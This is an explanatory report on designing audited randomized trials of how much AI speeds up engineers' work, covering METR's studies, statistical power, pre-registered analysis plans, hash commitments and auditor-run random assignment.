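Both intervals include zero, so the data alone do not show that AI helped either group. METR still believes that AI did help, and that the true savings were probably larger than the estimates, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

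More engineers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Of the participants it surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

This selection happens before tasks are randomly assigned, so random assignment cannot correct it. Suppose that, in the invented study, AI halves the time for a quarter of the tasks and saves 6% on the rest, which averages out to the usual −0.22, or a saving of 20%. If engineers keep all the tasks in that quarter out of the study, it will report a saving of 6%. The draw will still be fair and the records complete, and the auditor will find no gap in the assignment list because the missing tasks were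 never on it.

Unlike METR, which worked with volunteers, an AI company can require engineers in the study to log every task in its work tracker, and the auditor can check the study's task list against the tracker for omissions. Engineers could still keep a task out of the tracker, but they would have to do so before they knew which arm of the study it would be assigned to, and a sudden drop in new tickets would be visible.

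METR also had problems after assigning tasks to the two arms. Some engineers were less likely to finish tasks in the no-AI arm, and one finished no tasks in that arm. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the no-AI arm looked faster than it was. An auditor that holds the assignment list can at least count such tasks, and the analysis has to allow for them. Some engineers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the arms, for instance in how many tests they wrote. A study of time therefore needs a common standard for when a task is finished, such as approval by a reviewer who does not know which arm the task was in.

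### Time that belongs to several tasks

Several of METR's engineers did other work while an AI agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. For example, an engineer might spend six hours supervising three agents, each of which completes a task that would have taken her four hours without AI. If she logs the time from start to finish, each task took six hours, which is 50% longer than without AI. If she divides the six hours evenly among the tasks, each took two hours and AI made her twice as fast.

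Some engineers run several AI agents at once much more than others do. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions from seven of its own staff. The person who appeared to save the most time ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. This is only a correlation, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. But it suggests that a trial in which people do one task at a time understates what AI can do for someone who runs several agents. METR recommends letting participants work on several tasks at once, or giving them larger tasks they can divide among agents.

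The developer can avoid having to divide hours by randomizing a larger unit. If an engineer has AI for a whole day or a whole batch of tasks, it does not matter how she splits her attention within it, and the auditor needs only the total hours and the finished work. However, randomizing larger units gives fewer independent comparisons.

### METR's redesigns

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called its method of randomizing tasks "now unreliable". METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, in which more participants would keep to their assigned arm. It also considered giving everyone the same fixed task, and randomizing engineers instead of tasks. Other evidence would come from records of AI use, better questionnaires and tests of agents working alone.

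METR has since tried several of these. It ran the survey of technical workers between February and April. METR's *Notes* list an August study that looked for faster discovery in public records of mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity. In November, METR returned to random assignment with a fixed task.

### Why randomizing engineers needs a much larger study

If engineers get AI for all their tasks or for none, they no longer have a reason to hold back particular tasks that they might be assigned to do without AI. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part and warns that such a design has less *power*, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size.

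Researchers usually aim for 80% power. With a 95% confidence interval, this requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero for the interval to exclude zero, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 away for 80% of estimates to pass that line. In the invented study, which randomizes tasks, the smallest effect that meets this standard is

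2.8 × √(1.0²/400 + 1.0²/400) = 2.8 × 0.071 ≈ 0.20

or a time reduction of about 18%.

Now suppose that the developer randomizes the 40 engineers instead, with 20 in each arm, and that each still does 20 tasks. Fast and slow engineers no longer cancel out, because each of them appears in only one arm. An engineer's average has a variance of 0.25 from personal speed and 1.0/20 = 0.05 from the particular tasks, or 0.30 altogether. The smallest detectable effect becomes

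2.8 × √(0.30/20 + 0.30/20) = 2.8 × 0.173 ≈ 0.48

or a reduction of about 38%. If this study also produced an estimate of −0.22, its interval would run from a saving of 43% to a loss of 13%, which would be of little use to anyone.

Giving the engineers more tasks hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 people per arm. Even with unlimited tasks each, the study could not detect a reduction smaller than 36%. The developer would need 240 engineers to detect an 18% reduction again. It could also adjust for each engineer's earlier speed. If past records explained half of the variance between engineers, the smallest detectable reduction would be about 31%. But recent records come from people who were already using AI, and some of them gained more from it than others.

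Large firms employ enough engineers for this design. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three company experiments that randomly gave some of 4,867 engineers a coding assistant. Those with access completed 26% more tasks on average, but the researchers reported statistical uncertainty and differences between the experiments. The number of completed tasks is also a weak outcome measure when people can split their work into smaller tasks.

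### Randomizing teams and staggering a rollout

A study that randomizes teams has even fewer units, but it can include work that AI creates for colleagues. If AI helps an engineer write code in half the time and a teammate then spends an extra hour reviewing it, a study of the engineer's hours misses the extra hour. Chen and Stratton found this effect in data from 718 firms (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026). After firms adopted AI agents, coding productivity rose, but output rose less because reviews took longer and more code needed revision. But the firms chose when to adopt AI, so Chen and Stratton had to compare early adopters with late ones.

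A developer could randomize the order in which its own teams get a new model. Half the teams might receive it in the first week and the rest in the fifth, which gives four weeks of comparison and only requires the company to delay access for half its teams. An auditor can easily check this rollout against access logs. The plan should exclude the days just before each team's switch, when people are tempted to postpone difficult work until they have the new model.

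The main weakness of a staggered rollout is the small number of teams. If the 40 hypothetical engineers formed eight teams of five, each arm would have four teams. Even if teams differed only because their members did, the smallest detectable reduction would grow to about 44%, because eight team averages are too few to estimate well how much teams vary. Few developers have enough comparable teams for a precise result. A staggered rollout therefore works better as a supplement to a task-level study, to show whether extra review work is offsetting the savings on tasks.

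### Taking AI away for a day

A developer can compare each engineer with herself by removing her AI access for short periods. The auditor might pick the days at random, so that her personal speed cancels out as it does when tasks are randomized. Late notice is best, because an engineer who knows the day in advance can save work that AI helps with less, such as reading, for that day.

This design estimates how much people lose when AI is taken away, which may differ from how much they gained when they started using it. Engineers who have used agents for a year may be out of practice at working without them, and may be working on code that nobody ever read closely. Those are real effects of AI, but a developer shouldn't describe the loss on one day without AI as the long-run gain from using it.

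Stanford researchers attempted a large-scale day without AI in August 2026. Their registered trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), included 6,806 employees at an IT firm in India. The researchers assigned 849 people to work without AI and divided the rest between weaker and stronger Claude models. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning, and participants learned their condition only when they logged in. They then had two blocks of three and a half hours for programming tasks, which hidden tests scored automatically.

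Secrecy made it hard for participants to refuse the no-AI arm in advance. But the researchers assigned no one from sales, marketing and similar departments to that arm, because they thought it unfair to ask people who could not code to program without AI. Instead, they assumed those employees would score zero without AI. That is reasonable for the tasks in question, but it was not measured, and an AI developer whose non-programmers now write code with agents would have to make a similar assumption.

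### Google's trial and the choice of a fixed task

Fixed tasks prevent engineers from holding work back, since everyone does the same thing. Google used this design on its own staff in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, report that 96 Google engineers completed a questionnaire and a training session before being randomly assigned to work with or without three AI features. They then had to add a logging service to existing code they had not seen before, and the task ended when all tests passed.

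In Google's trial, engineers with AI were about 21% faster after adjustment for other factors, although the confidence interval was wide. The trial would suit an auditor in several respects. A separate team recruited the participants, and Google's systems recorded the time, so the result did not depend on anyone's memory. The sessions should also have taken little of the engineers' time, at most about four hours each and less than 400 hours in total. But everyone who designed, ran and reported the trial worked at Google, and outsiders have no independent record of the assignments or times.

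Choosing the task is the bigger problem. Google's team started from the task in an earlier experiment, which found that AI made people 56% faster at writing a simple web server. Becker and colleagues point out that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Google wanted a task closer to its engineers' real work and found a much smaller effect. The tools and people also differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that a developer could change its result substantially by trying several tasks and keeping one.

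Bennett and colleagues removed every task that the strongest available model solved at the first attempt. Removing them suits a study of what human expertise adds, but it would understate how much time AI saves in a normal week. For an internal uplift study, the auditor should draw tasks at random from a list of recent real work and keep them secret until the session starts. The result then applies to the whole list, not just to a hand-picked task.

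METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) applies the design to AI research. Participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

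The script's running time is an objective measure, and the eight-hour limit controls the cost. However, the speed-up might differ at another level of performance, and one pilot on one well-defined task cannot represent a research programme, in which researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth optimizing.

### What a weaker model cannot replace

METR's pilot compared a stronger model with a weaker one. The main advantage of this design is that nobody has to be persuaded to work without AI. The disadvantage is that it doesn't measure the total effect of AI. Suppose a new model saves 20% of the time that work takes with last year's model. If last year's model saved no time compared with working by hand, the total saving is 20%. If it halved the time, the total saving is 60%. Multiplying results from separate studies can give the total effect only if the studies have similar tasks,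 people and outcomes, which they seldom do.

The choice of comparison matters for thresholds such as Anthropic's, which refers to a time before AI contributed much. A developer that wanted a low figure could compare its new model with one from two months earlier and truthfully report a small gain. The plan should therefore name the weaker model and explain why it was chosen, and the developer has to keep that exact version running until the study ends. Smaller gains also take larger studies to detect. The hypothetical study would need about 2,800 tasks, instead of 800, to detect a saving of 10%.

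A no-AI arm is still feasible in late 2026, but it now takes up a lot of engineers' time. Suppose that a task in the invented study takes five hours on average with AI. If AI saves 20% of the time, doing 400 tasks without it takes 500 extra hours. If AI halves the time, it takes 2,000 extra hours, about a year's work for one engineer. As AI saves more time, the no-AI arm adds more hours, and it becomes harder to stop engineers in that arm from using AI anyway. Kwa writes that engineers' preference for AI has already prevented METR from measuring uplift in a randomized trial.

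But METR asked volunteers to give up AI for half the work they submitted, and an employer can ask for much less because the arms do not have to be equal. Bennett and colleagues assigned only one in five of their coders to work without AI. If the invented study did the same, with 160 tasks in the no-AI arm and 640 in the AI arm, the smallest reduction it could detect would rise only from 18% to 22%, and the extra hours would fall by 60%.

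For most developers, the best compromise is probably to compare a stronger and a weaker model on everyday work, and to add a small no-AI arm on fixed tasks that take no more than a day. The no-AI arm would show roughly how much difference the weaker model makes compared with no AI. It could not show this for projects that take weeks, where AI may now matter most and hardly anyone would agree to work without it.

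## Registering hypotheses and analyses in advance

Once a developer has chosen its comparison, it still has to decide when a task counts as finished, whether to drop a task that took six weeks, and many other details. Most of these questions have several reasonable answers, each of which can produce a different uplift estimate, so the pre-analysis plan has to settle them in advance. The developer registers the plan by filing it with a public registry or the auditor, either of which can later prove what it contained and when it arrived.

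### Twenty chances to find an effect

Researchers often summarize a result with a *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least that far from zero if AI in fact made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which usually means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. An analysis of a useless tool therefore has a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect. The chance that at least one of 20 independent analyses will do so is

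1 − 0.95^20 = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

or 64%. About half of the false results would be slowdowns, but a developer that counted only time savings would still have a 40% chance of finding one.

An analyst could easily run 20 analyses in the invented study by trying every combination of five outcomes, two ways of handling very long tasks and two statistical models. Across 20 separate studies, the chance of at least one false result would be 64%. It would be lower here because the analyses share the same data and tend to agree, but still well above 5%.

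Experiments on AI give researchers even more choices, because the AI itself has settings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Combining nine models with different instructions, questions and other settings gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than people usually do, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher who reported only a few of these versions could have supported almost any conclusion.

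### A specimen plan

A short plan for the invented study might contain the following entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Access to the developer's current internal model changes the time that engineers take per task |
| Decision rule | The developer may claim a saving if the whole 95% interval for the difference in log hours is below zero. It may claim that the saving is less than a third if the whole interval is above −0.41 |
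| Staff | The 40 engineers on a list lodged with the auditor |
| Tasks | Each engineer's first 20 new tickets that she expects to take between 30 minutes and 40 hours without AI. She records this forecast before the auditor assigns the task |
| Primary outcome | Natural logarithm of working hours until a reviewer who does not know the arm approves the work. An engineer who works on several tasks at once divides her time equally among them |
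| Secondary outcomes | Total hours per arm, and the share of tasks that the reviewer sends back |
| Exclusions | Duplicate tickets only, which the auditor identifies without seeing the arm or the hours |
| Models and tools | AI arm: one exact model version in the company's standard coding tool. No-AI arm: the same tool with all generative features off, and a search engine without AI summaries |
| Sample size and stopping | 800 tasks, with ten per engineer in each arm. Data lock comes four weeks after the last assignment, and nobody compares the arms before then |
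| Missing data | An unfinished task counts as taking at least the hours logged so far |
| Statistical model | Regression of log hours on arm, with a separate baseline for each engineer. Every task stays in its assigned arm |
| Code | A script already tested on simulated data, lodged with the plan |

The decision rule has two parts because a developer may want either a high or a low figure. A difference of −0.41 corresponds to a saving of a third, or working 1.5 times as fast. If the study gives the usual estimate of −0.22, with an interval from −0.36 to −0.08, the developer may claim both that AI saves time and that the saving is less than a third. With only 80 tasks and the same estimate, the interval would run from −0.66 to 0.22, anything from a saving of 48% to a loss of 25%. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could then truthfully report "no significant effect", but the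 plan would require it to call the study inconclusive.

The list of engineers stops the developer from adding AI enthusiasts halfway through, but not from choosing them at the start. A company with years of usage logs can look up which teams gain most from AI and then register a study of those teams. Vaccaro's template for registering experiments requires researchers to disclose their pilot tests and say whether early results shaped the hypotheses. The same requirement would work here, so the developer should list every pilot and every earlier analysis of the same people's work.

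The plan has only one primary outcome, as Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The developer must also report the secondary outcomes, whatever the results, but cannot present one of them as the main result.

Exclusion rules need particular care because they can bias the result even when they apply equally to both arms. Suppose the developer drops every task that takes more than 2.7 times the engineer's typical time without AI. If AI cuts task time by 20%, this rule removes about 16% of the tasks in the no-AI arm but only 11% in the AI arm, because AI brings some of the long tasks under the limit. The measured saving falls to 14%.

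The entry for models and tools should give the exact version, the standing instructions to the model, and any limits on the computing it may use per task. A product name is not enough, because a company can change a model's behaviour and keep the same name. The no-AI arm needs an equally exact description, because many ordinary tools now include AI features.

Developers also need a stopping rule, since looking at the results early gives them extra chances to find an effect. If a developer tested the data after every 160 tasks and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, a useless tool would have about a 14% chance of appearing to make a difference. The plan can still allow a pause when something breaks. Kelly and colleagues suggest setting numerical triggers in advance, such as a set number of dropouts. These triggers should depend on data quality and never on the difference between the arms.

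The specimen plan keeps unfinished tasks in the analysis by treating the hours logged as a minimum completion time, which a standard statistical method can handle. The developer should then repeat the analysis under extreme assumptions. It could give every unfinished task in the AI arm the longest time in the study and leave those in the no-AI arm at the hours logged, then swap the assumptions between the arms.

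The statistical model can be a single line:

log hours = engineer's baseline + *b* × AI + error

Here AI is 1 for tasks in the AI arm and 0 for the others, and *b* is the difference the study aims to estimate. Tasks count in their assigned arm even if the engineer ignored the assignment, a rule called *intention-to-treat analysis*. Without this rule, an analyst could move those tasks to the other arm, and the arms would no longer be randomly assigned.

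The developer could also adjust for the engineers' forecasts, as METR did in its first experiment. If each engineer's forecasts in the invented study had the same correlation of 0.6 with her actual times, adjusting for them would cut the standard error from 0.071 to 0.057, and the study could detect a saving as small as 15%, instead of 18%. The developer should state in the plan whether it will make this adjustment.

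Writing the analysis code in advance exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a prose plan. The developer generates fake data with a known effect, adds problems such as missing hours and duplicate tickets, and runs its script on the data. If the fake effect is zero, about 50 of 1,000 simulated studies should give p below 0.05. If the fake saving is 20%, the estimates should average 20% and nearly nine in ten of the studies should detect it. Testing on fake data also catches coding mistakes, which are common. Kelly and colleagues cite research that found significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

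### Keeping the plan secret

An AI company may not want competitors to know which model it is testing, or on what work. It can still register the plan in any of three ways, or combine them.

Under an *embargo*, a registry stores the plan and publishes it on a set date. Some registries also let researchers hide parts of an entry. Bojinov (2026) registered *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial of AI agents inside a large company, on 16 February 2026, the day before it was due to start. The public entry gives the main outcome (the quality of people's work) and the expected number of participants (about 2,000 out of a workforce of roughly 7,000). The analysis plan, which contains the method for scoring quality, is available only on request, so outsiders know that the trial exists but cannot yet check whether the researchers keep to that method. An AI developer that hides its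 plan in this way should announce a date for releasing it.

The developer can instead deposit the whole plan with the auditor. This is the most useful option, because the auditor can object to a vague plan while there is still time to fix it. But the public has to trust the auditor about when the plan was deposited and what was in it.

A *hash commitment* removes the need for that trust. A standard program turns the plan into a short string of characters, which the developer publishes on the day of registration. Changing even a comma in the plan would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan that produces the same string. When the developer releases the plan, anyone can run the program on it and check that the strings match. The developer should first add random text to the file, because otherwise a competitor could guess likely plans and test each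 one against the string. The developer can commit to the list of assignments in the same way.

A published hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date. A developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal the one that suited its results. The auditor should therefore also hold the plan itself and allow only one current version per study, with a new hash for each amendment.

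### A register of every study

Even if every study has a good plan, a developer can still choose which studies to publish. Suppose it runs the invented study 20 times on a useless tool, each time with a flawless plan, and publishes only a study that shows a significant saving. The published saving will be at least 13%, and an audit of that study will find nothing wrong.

The auditor needs a register of every uplift study the developer starts, including pilots and studies it later abandons. The developer should enter each study before the first assignment, giving its number, start date, planned size and current status. Even if the details stay secret, the auditor can then publish a sentence such as "The developer started seven studies this year, of which it has published two, is still running four and abandoned one after 90 tasks."

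The developer could leave a study off the register, but taking AI away from engineers leaves evidence. Somebody has to change their access rights and tell them why, so the auditor can check the access records and ask the engineers. An analysis of old usage logs leaves much less evidence. One person can run it in an afternoon and rerun it with different settings if the result is disappointing. An auditor should treat any uplift figure from existing logs as exploratory, even if the developer says it planned the analysis first.

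### Evidence from medicine and economics

Medicine has the longest experience with public registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials, funded by a US government institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been on a public register before publication.

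Kaplan and Irvin say this comparison cannot show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Their stronger evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had not declared a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented that benefit as their main result.

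Registration works less well when nobody compares the published report with the plan. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 and found discrepancies in 58. The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes specified in advance and added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the discrepancies changed the trials' conclusions, so their count does not show how many findings were false.

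COMPare also sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every one they received. An uplift auditor with publication rights would not need an editor's permission to publish. The workload is also manageable, since COMPare needed between one and seven hours per trial. The auditor should publish a list of every planned outcome alongside what the developer reported.

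The register also has to preserve old versions of each plan. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that many researchers changed their primary outcomes after the trial's listed start or even its completion, and links such changes to the reporting of significant results.

The best evidence on how detailed a plan must be comes from economics. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce P-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. They examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Registered trials showed about as much p-hacking as unregistered ones, but those that also had a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less.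 In the published version, they explain that many registrations contain no plan, or one too vague to constrain researchers.

This is also a correlation, and researchers who write complete plans may be more careful in other ways. But a plan can only prevent choices it mentions, which could explain the correlation. A developer that registers "We will test whether AI makes engineers more productive" can still make almost every choice about measurement and analysis after seeing the data.

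### A registered null result and a later estimate

A trial of laboratory work shows how readers benefit when researchers separate planned from unplanned results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants used safe materials to work on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

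The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% *credible interval* of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

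A company that wanted to reassure the public could quote the first result, and one that wanted to advertise its model could quote the second. Readers can weigh them properly because Hong and colleagues state which one they had planned. The planned result rests on only nine successes in total, so its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The combined estimate is probably the better guess about these novices because it uses much more of the data, and the other statistical models the team tried gave broadly similar answers. But the team chose the method after seeing the results, so a new trial should test it.

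The result also depended on which participants were counted. In the cell-growing task, 69% of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). A team without a plan could have reported only the second comparison and called it significant. Hong and colleagues had planned the analysis of all participants as their primary one, and they reported both.

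Their sample turned out to be too small. They had expected 19% of people without AI and 40% of people with it to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer can reduce this risk by running a larger pilot or registering a fallback outcome in case too few people finish.

### When the model changes during the study

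The most practical objection to fixed plans is that AI changes too quickly for them. A member of the laboratory trial's team, writing for METR, reported that four new frontier models came out during the trial. AI companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. By the time a developer completes its planned study, the results may apply to a model that nobody uses anymore.

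A plan can allow for changes the developer can foresee. Vaccaro recommends if-then rules, such as using harder questions if participants in the pilot get more than 90% right. For an uplift study, the simplest rule is to keep the original model running until the end. If the developer will not do that, the plan can require it to switch the whole AI arm to the new model on the same day and report the effect before the switch, after it, and overall.

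Switching models during a study makes the estimate for each model less precise. If the invented study switched halfway through, each model would have 400 tasks, 200 in each arm, and the standard error for each would be 0.10 instead of 0.07. The smallest saving the study could detect would then be 24% for each model, compared with 18% if it used one model throughout. The overall estimate would be as precise as before, but it would describe a mixture of two models.

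Hong and colleagues gave their AI group access to new models as three companies released them. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This was reasonable because the trial measured what novices could do with the best available models, but it would be a poor approach for a study of a single model.

The developer needs to record unforeseen changes in dated amendments. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began, but the full analysis plan only later, before the analysts learned who had been in which group. In the later plan, they replaced their original statistical test because it does not work well with so few successes. After the laboratory work had ended, they also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. Because such a change could look suspicious, it matters that the people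 who decided on it did not know which group it would favour.

An AI company cannot easily claim that it changed its analysis plan without knowing the results. Its managers can see the logged hours and learn each assignment as the auditor releases it, so they could work out the difference between the arms at any time. The date of an amendment therefore proves little once engineers have finished the first tasks. For each amendment, the auditor should record what data the person proposing it could see, and publish the result under both the old and the new rule. If the developer could already have known the outcome, the new analysis is exploratory.

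Developers can also save time by reusing a plan. The METR post proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. A developer that repeated its uplift study on this schedule would mostly just need to update the model version and the staff list. Measuring the same outcome each time would make it easier to see whether uplift is growing.

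### Stricter rules, and a case against testing

Kelly and colleagues drew on experience from medicine, economics and other fields to write 33 guidelines for randomized trials of AI. They want researchers to register these trials in advance and report every deviation. They also propose that new claims about AI's effects generally require a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This would cut the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent analyses from 64% to under 10%. The invented study's typical result, with a p-value of about 0.002, would still qualify. But the study would need about 1,360 tasks instead of 800 to keep an 80% chance of detecting an 18% saving.

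The stricter limit protects readers from exaggerated claims of uplift. But it would also help a developer that wanted to report a low figure, because more of the real effects would fail the test. Where a safety threshold applies, the developer should also have to show that the confidence interval excludes the threshold, as in the specimen plan.

Kelly and colleagues also rank studies by how much outsiders can check. At the first level, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they also share their data and code. At the third, an independent party also verifies the material, including whether the registration was complete and came before data collection. A strict reading would leave a company that cannot publish its data at the lowest level, even if an auditor had checked everything, so the ranking needs a place for evidence that only an auditor may see. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge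 that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the emphasis on formal tests. After testing a protocol with volunteers, the researchers concluded that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies. They prefer to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on a single answer.

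Detailed description is valuable because an average time saving cannot explain why some engineers gain and others lose. But some decisions about AI depend on a number, as Anthropic's acceleration threshold shows, and description leaves a company free to pick its most flattering examples. As Vaccaro points out, a plan doesn't have to include a hypothesis test, since researchers can instead commit to reporting an estimate and its interval. They can also commit in advance to how they will choose examples, for instance by having the auditor draw 20 tasks at random for interviews.

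## Having the auditor assign treatment

A registered plan specifies how the developer will compare the two arms, but not which tasks go into each arm. If the developer assigns the tasks itself, outsiders have to trust that it did so randomly. The auditor should assign them instead, using a random procedure that outsiders can check.

Unlike a coin toss, a random draw made by computer can be checked afterwards. Most programs generate random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*. The same seed always gives the same assignments, so anyone with the seed, the program and the task list can repeat the draw. But whoever chooses the seed could try thousands in private and keep a convenient one. So nobody should be able to choose the seed after seeing the list, or change the list after seeing the seed.

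### When the developer knows the tasks in advance

Suppose that the 800 tasks in the invented study come from an existing backlog. The draw then takes six steps.

1. The auditor generates a long secret number and publishes its hash before it has seen the task list.
2. The developer freezes the list, with each task's number, engineer, description and forecast hours. It lodges a hash of the list, and another of the assignment program, with the auditor.
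3. At a time named in the plan, say noon the next day, both parties note the next value from a *randomness beacon*. This is a public service that issues a new random number at regular intervals. The US standards agency NIST has run one that does so every minute.
4. The auditor joins its secret to the beacon value to form the seed, and runs the program. The program hashes the seed together with each task's number, which gives every task an unpredictable value. It then sorts each engineer's 20 tasks by these values and puts the first ten in the AI arm.
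5. The auditor reveals each assignment when the engineer is ready to start the task.
6. After data lock, the auditor publishes the secret. Anyone with the list can now check the hashes, rerun the program and compare the assignments.

The program needs only the task numbers and a code for each engineer. The developer can publish these with a separate hash and keep the task descriptions private.

The auditor's secret stops the developer from working out all 800 assignments on the first day. The beacon value stops the auditor from picking a secret that produces the assignments it wants, even if the developer has leaked the list. Some studies need only one of the two. The beacon is enough if teams need to know the whole schedule of a staggered rollout at the start, because the assignments then don't have to be secret. The auditor's secret is enough for readers who trust the auditor and the developer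 not to collude.

### When tasks arrive one by one

Engineers rarely know their tasks months ahead. In the specimen plan, each engineer's first 20 suitable tickets enter the study as they come up, so the auditor needs an online service that can assign each ticket to treatment or control within minutes.

1. The engineer describes the task, states what will count as finished, and forecasts how long it would take her without AI.
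2. She submits the entry. The service locks it, stamps the time, gives it the next number and sends the auditor a copy. The task is now in the study, whatever happens to it.
3. The service combines the auditor's secret, the task's number and the next beacon value, and computes the arm from them.
4. It sends the arm to the engineer and to the company's access system at the same moment, and logs both messages.
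5. After data lock, the auditor publishes the secret, and anyone with the log can recompute every assignment.

The beacon issues its value only after the lock, so even the auditor cannot know the next arm in advance. If the service breaks down, the task should wait, because letting a team lead assign arms by hand, even for an afternoon, would defeat the purpose of outside randomization.

An engineer who dislikes her assignment might close the ticket and resubmit it in slightly different words. One extra try would raise her chance of getting the arm she wants from 50% to 75%. The service should flag similar descriptions, and the auditor should hold her to the first assignment. The service should also release only one assignment at a time, since an engineer with five assigned tickets could do the AI ones first and leave the rest until the study ends.

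### Allocation concealment

Both procedures provide *allocation concealment*, which means that nobody can know a task's arm until the task is irrevocably in the study. Random assignment does not guarantee this by itself. A team lead who can see that the next assignment is to the AI arm can submit an easy ticket, and save a hard one for the no-AI arm. The list is still perfectly random, but the arms no longer contain comparable tasks. (Concealment cannot stop engineers from keeping a task out of the study altogether.)

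Medical researchers have taken elaborate precautions to keep assignments hidden. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a leading reporting standard for randomized trials, quotes a trial that used sealed envelopes lined with foil so that nobody could read the contents against a bright light. Staff wrote the patient's name on each envelope, and carbon paper copied it onto the card inside. A second researcher later watched videotapes to confirm that the envelopes were still sealed when staff wrote the names.

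The CONSORT commentary describes assignment by a third party as preferable, and recommends that the people who create the assignment list be separate from those who enrol participants. It also rejects rules such as alternation or date of birth, because staff can predict the next assignment. If a developer gave AI to all even-numbered tickets, staff could likewise predict which tickets would get it.

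*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz and colleagues, 1995), which provides the best-known evidence on concealment, examined 250 trials from reviews of care in pregnancy and childbirth. Compared with well-concealed trials, those with inadequate concealment exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds of an outcome by 41%, and those that did not describe their method clearly exaggerated it by 30%. An exaggeration of 41% would make a useless treatment appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by the same percentage.

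Later estimates are much smaller. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, combined seven studies of this kind and found an average exaggeration of 10% (interval 3% to 16%). The exaggeration was 20% for subjective outcomes, with little sign of any for deaths and other objective outcomes. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of research up to August 2020, reports a significant link between poor concealment and larger effects in 11 of 18 studies of yes-or-no outcomes, but only one of six studies of continuous outcomes. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average.

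Task time is a continuous and fairly objective outcome, so this evidence suggests that poor concealment would do little harm in a typical uplift study. But the evidence is weak, because trials with poor concealment often have other faults too, and an average near zero can hide large errors in both directions. *The unpredictability paradox*, a review of comparisons between randomized and non-randomized trials, notes that failing to conceal a random allocation can shrink, mask or reverse an effect as well as inflate it. An auditor also has to worry about one particular developer with a motive to skew the result, and an average over hundreds of medical trials is a poor guide to that case. Concealment takes only a minute or two per task, so skipping it would gain little.

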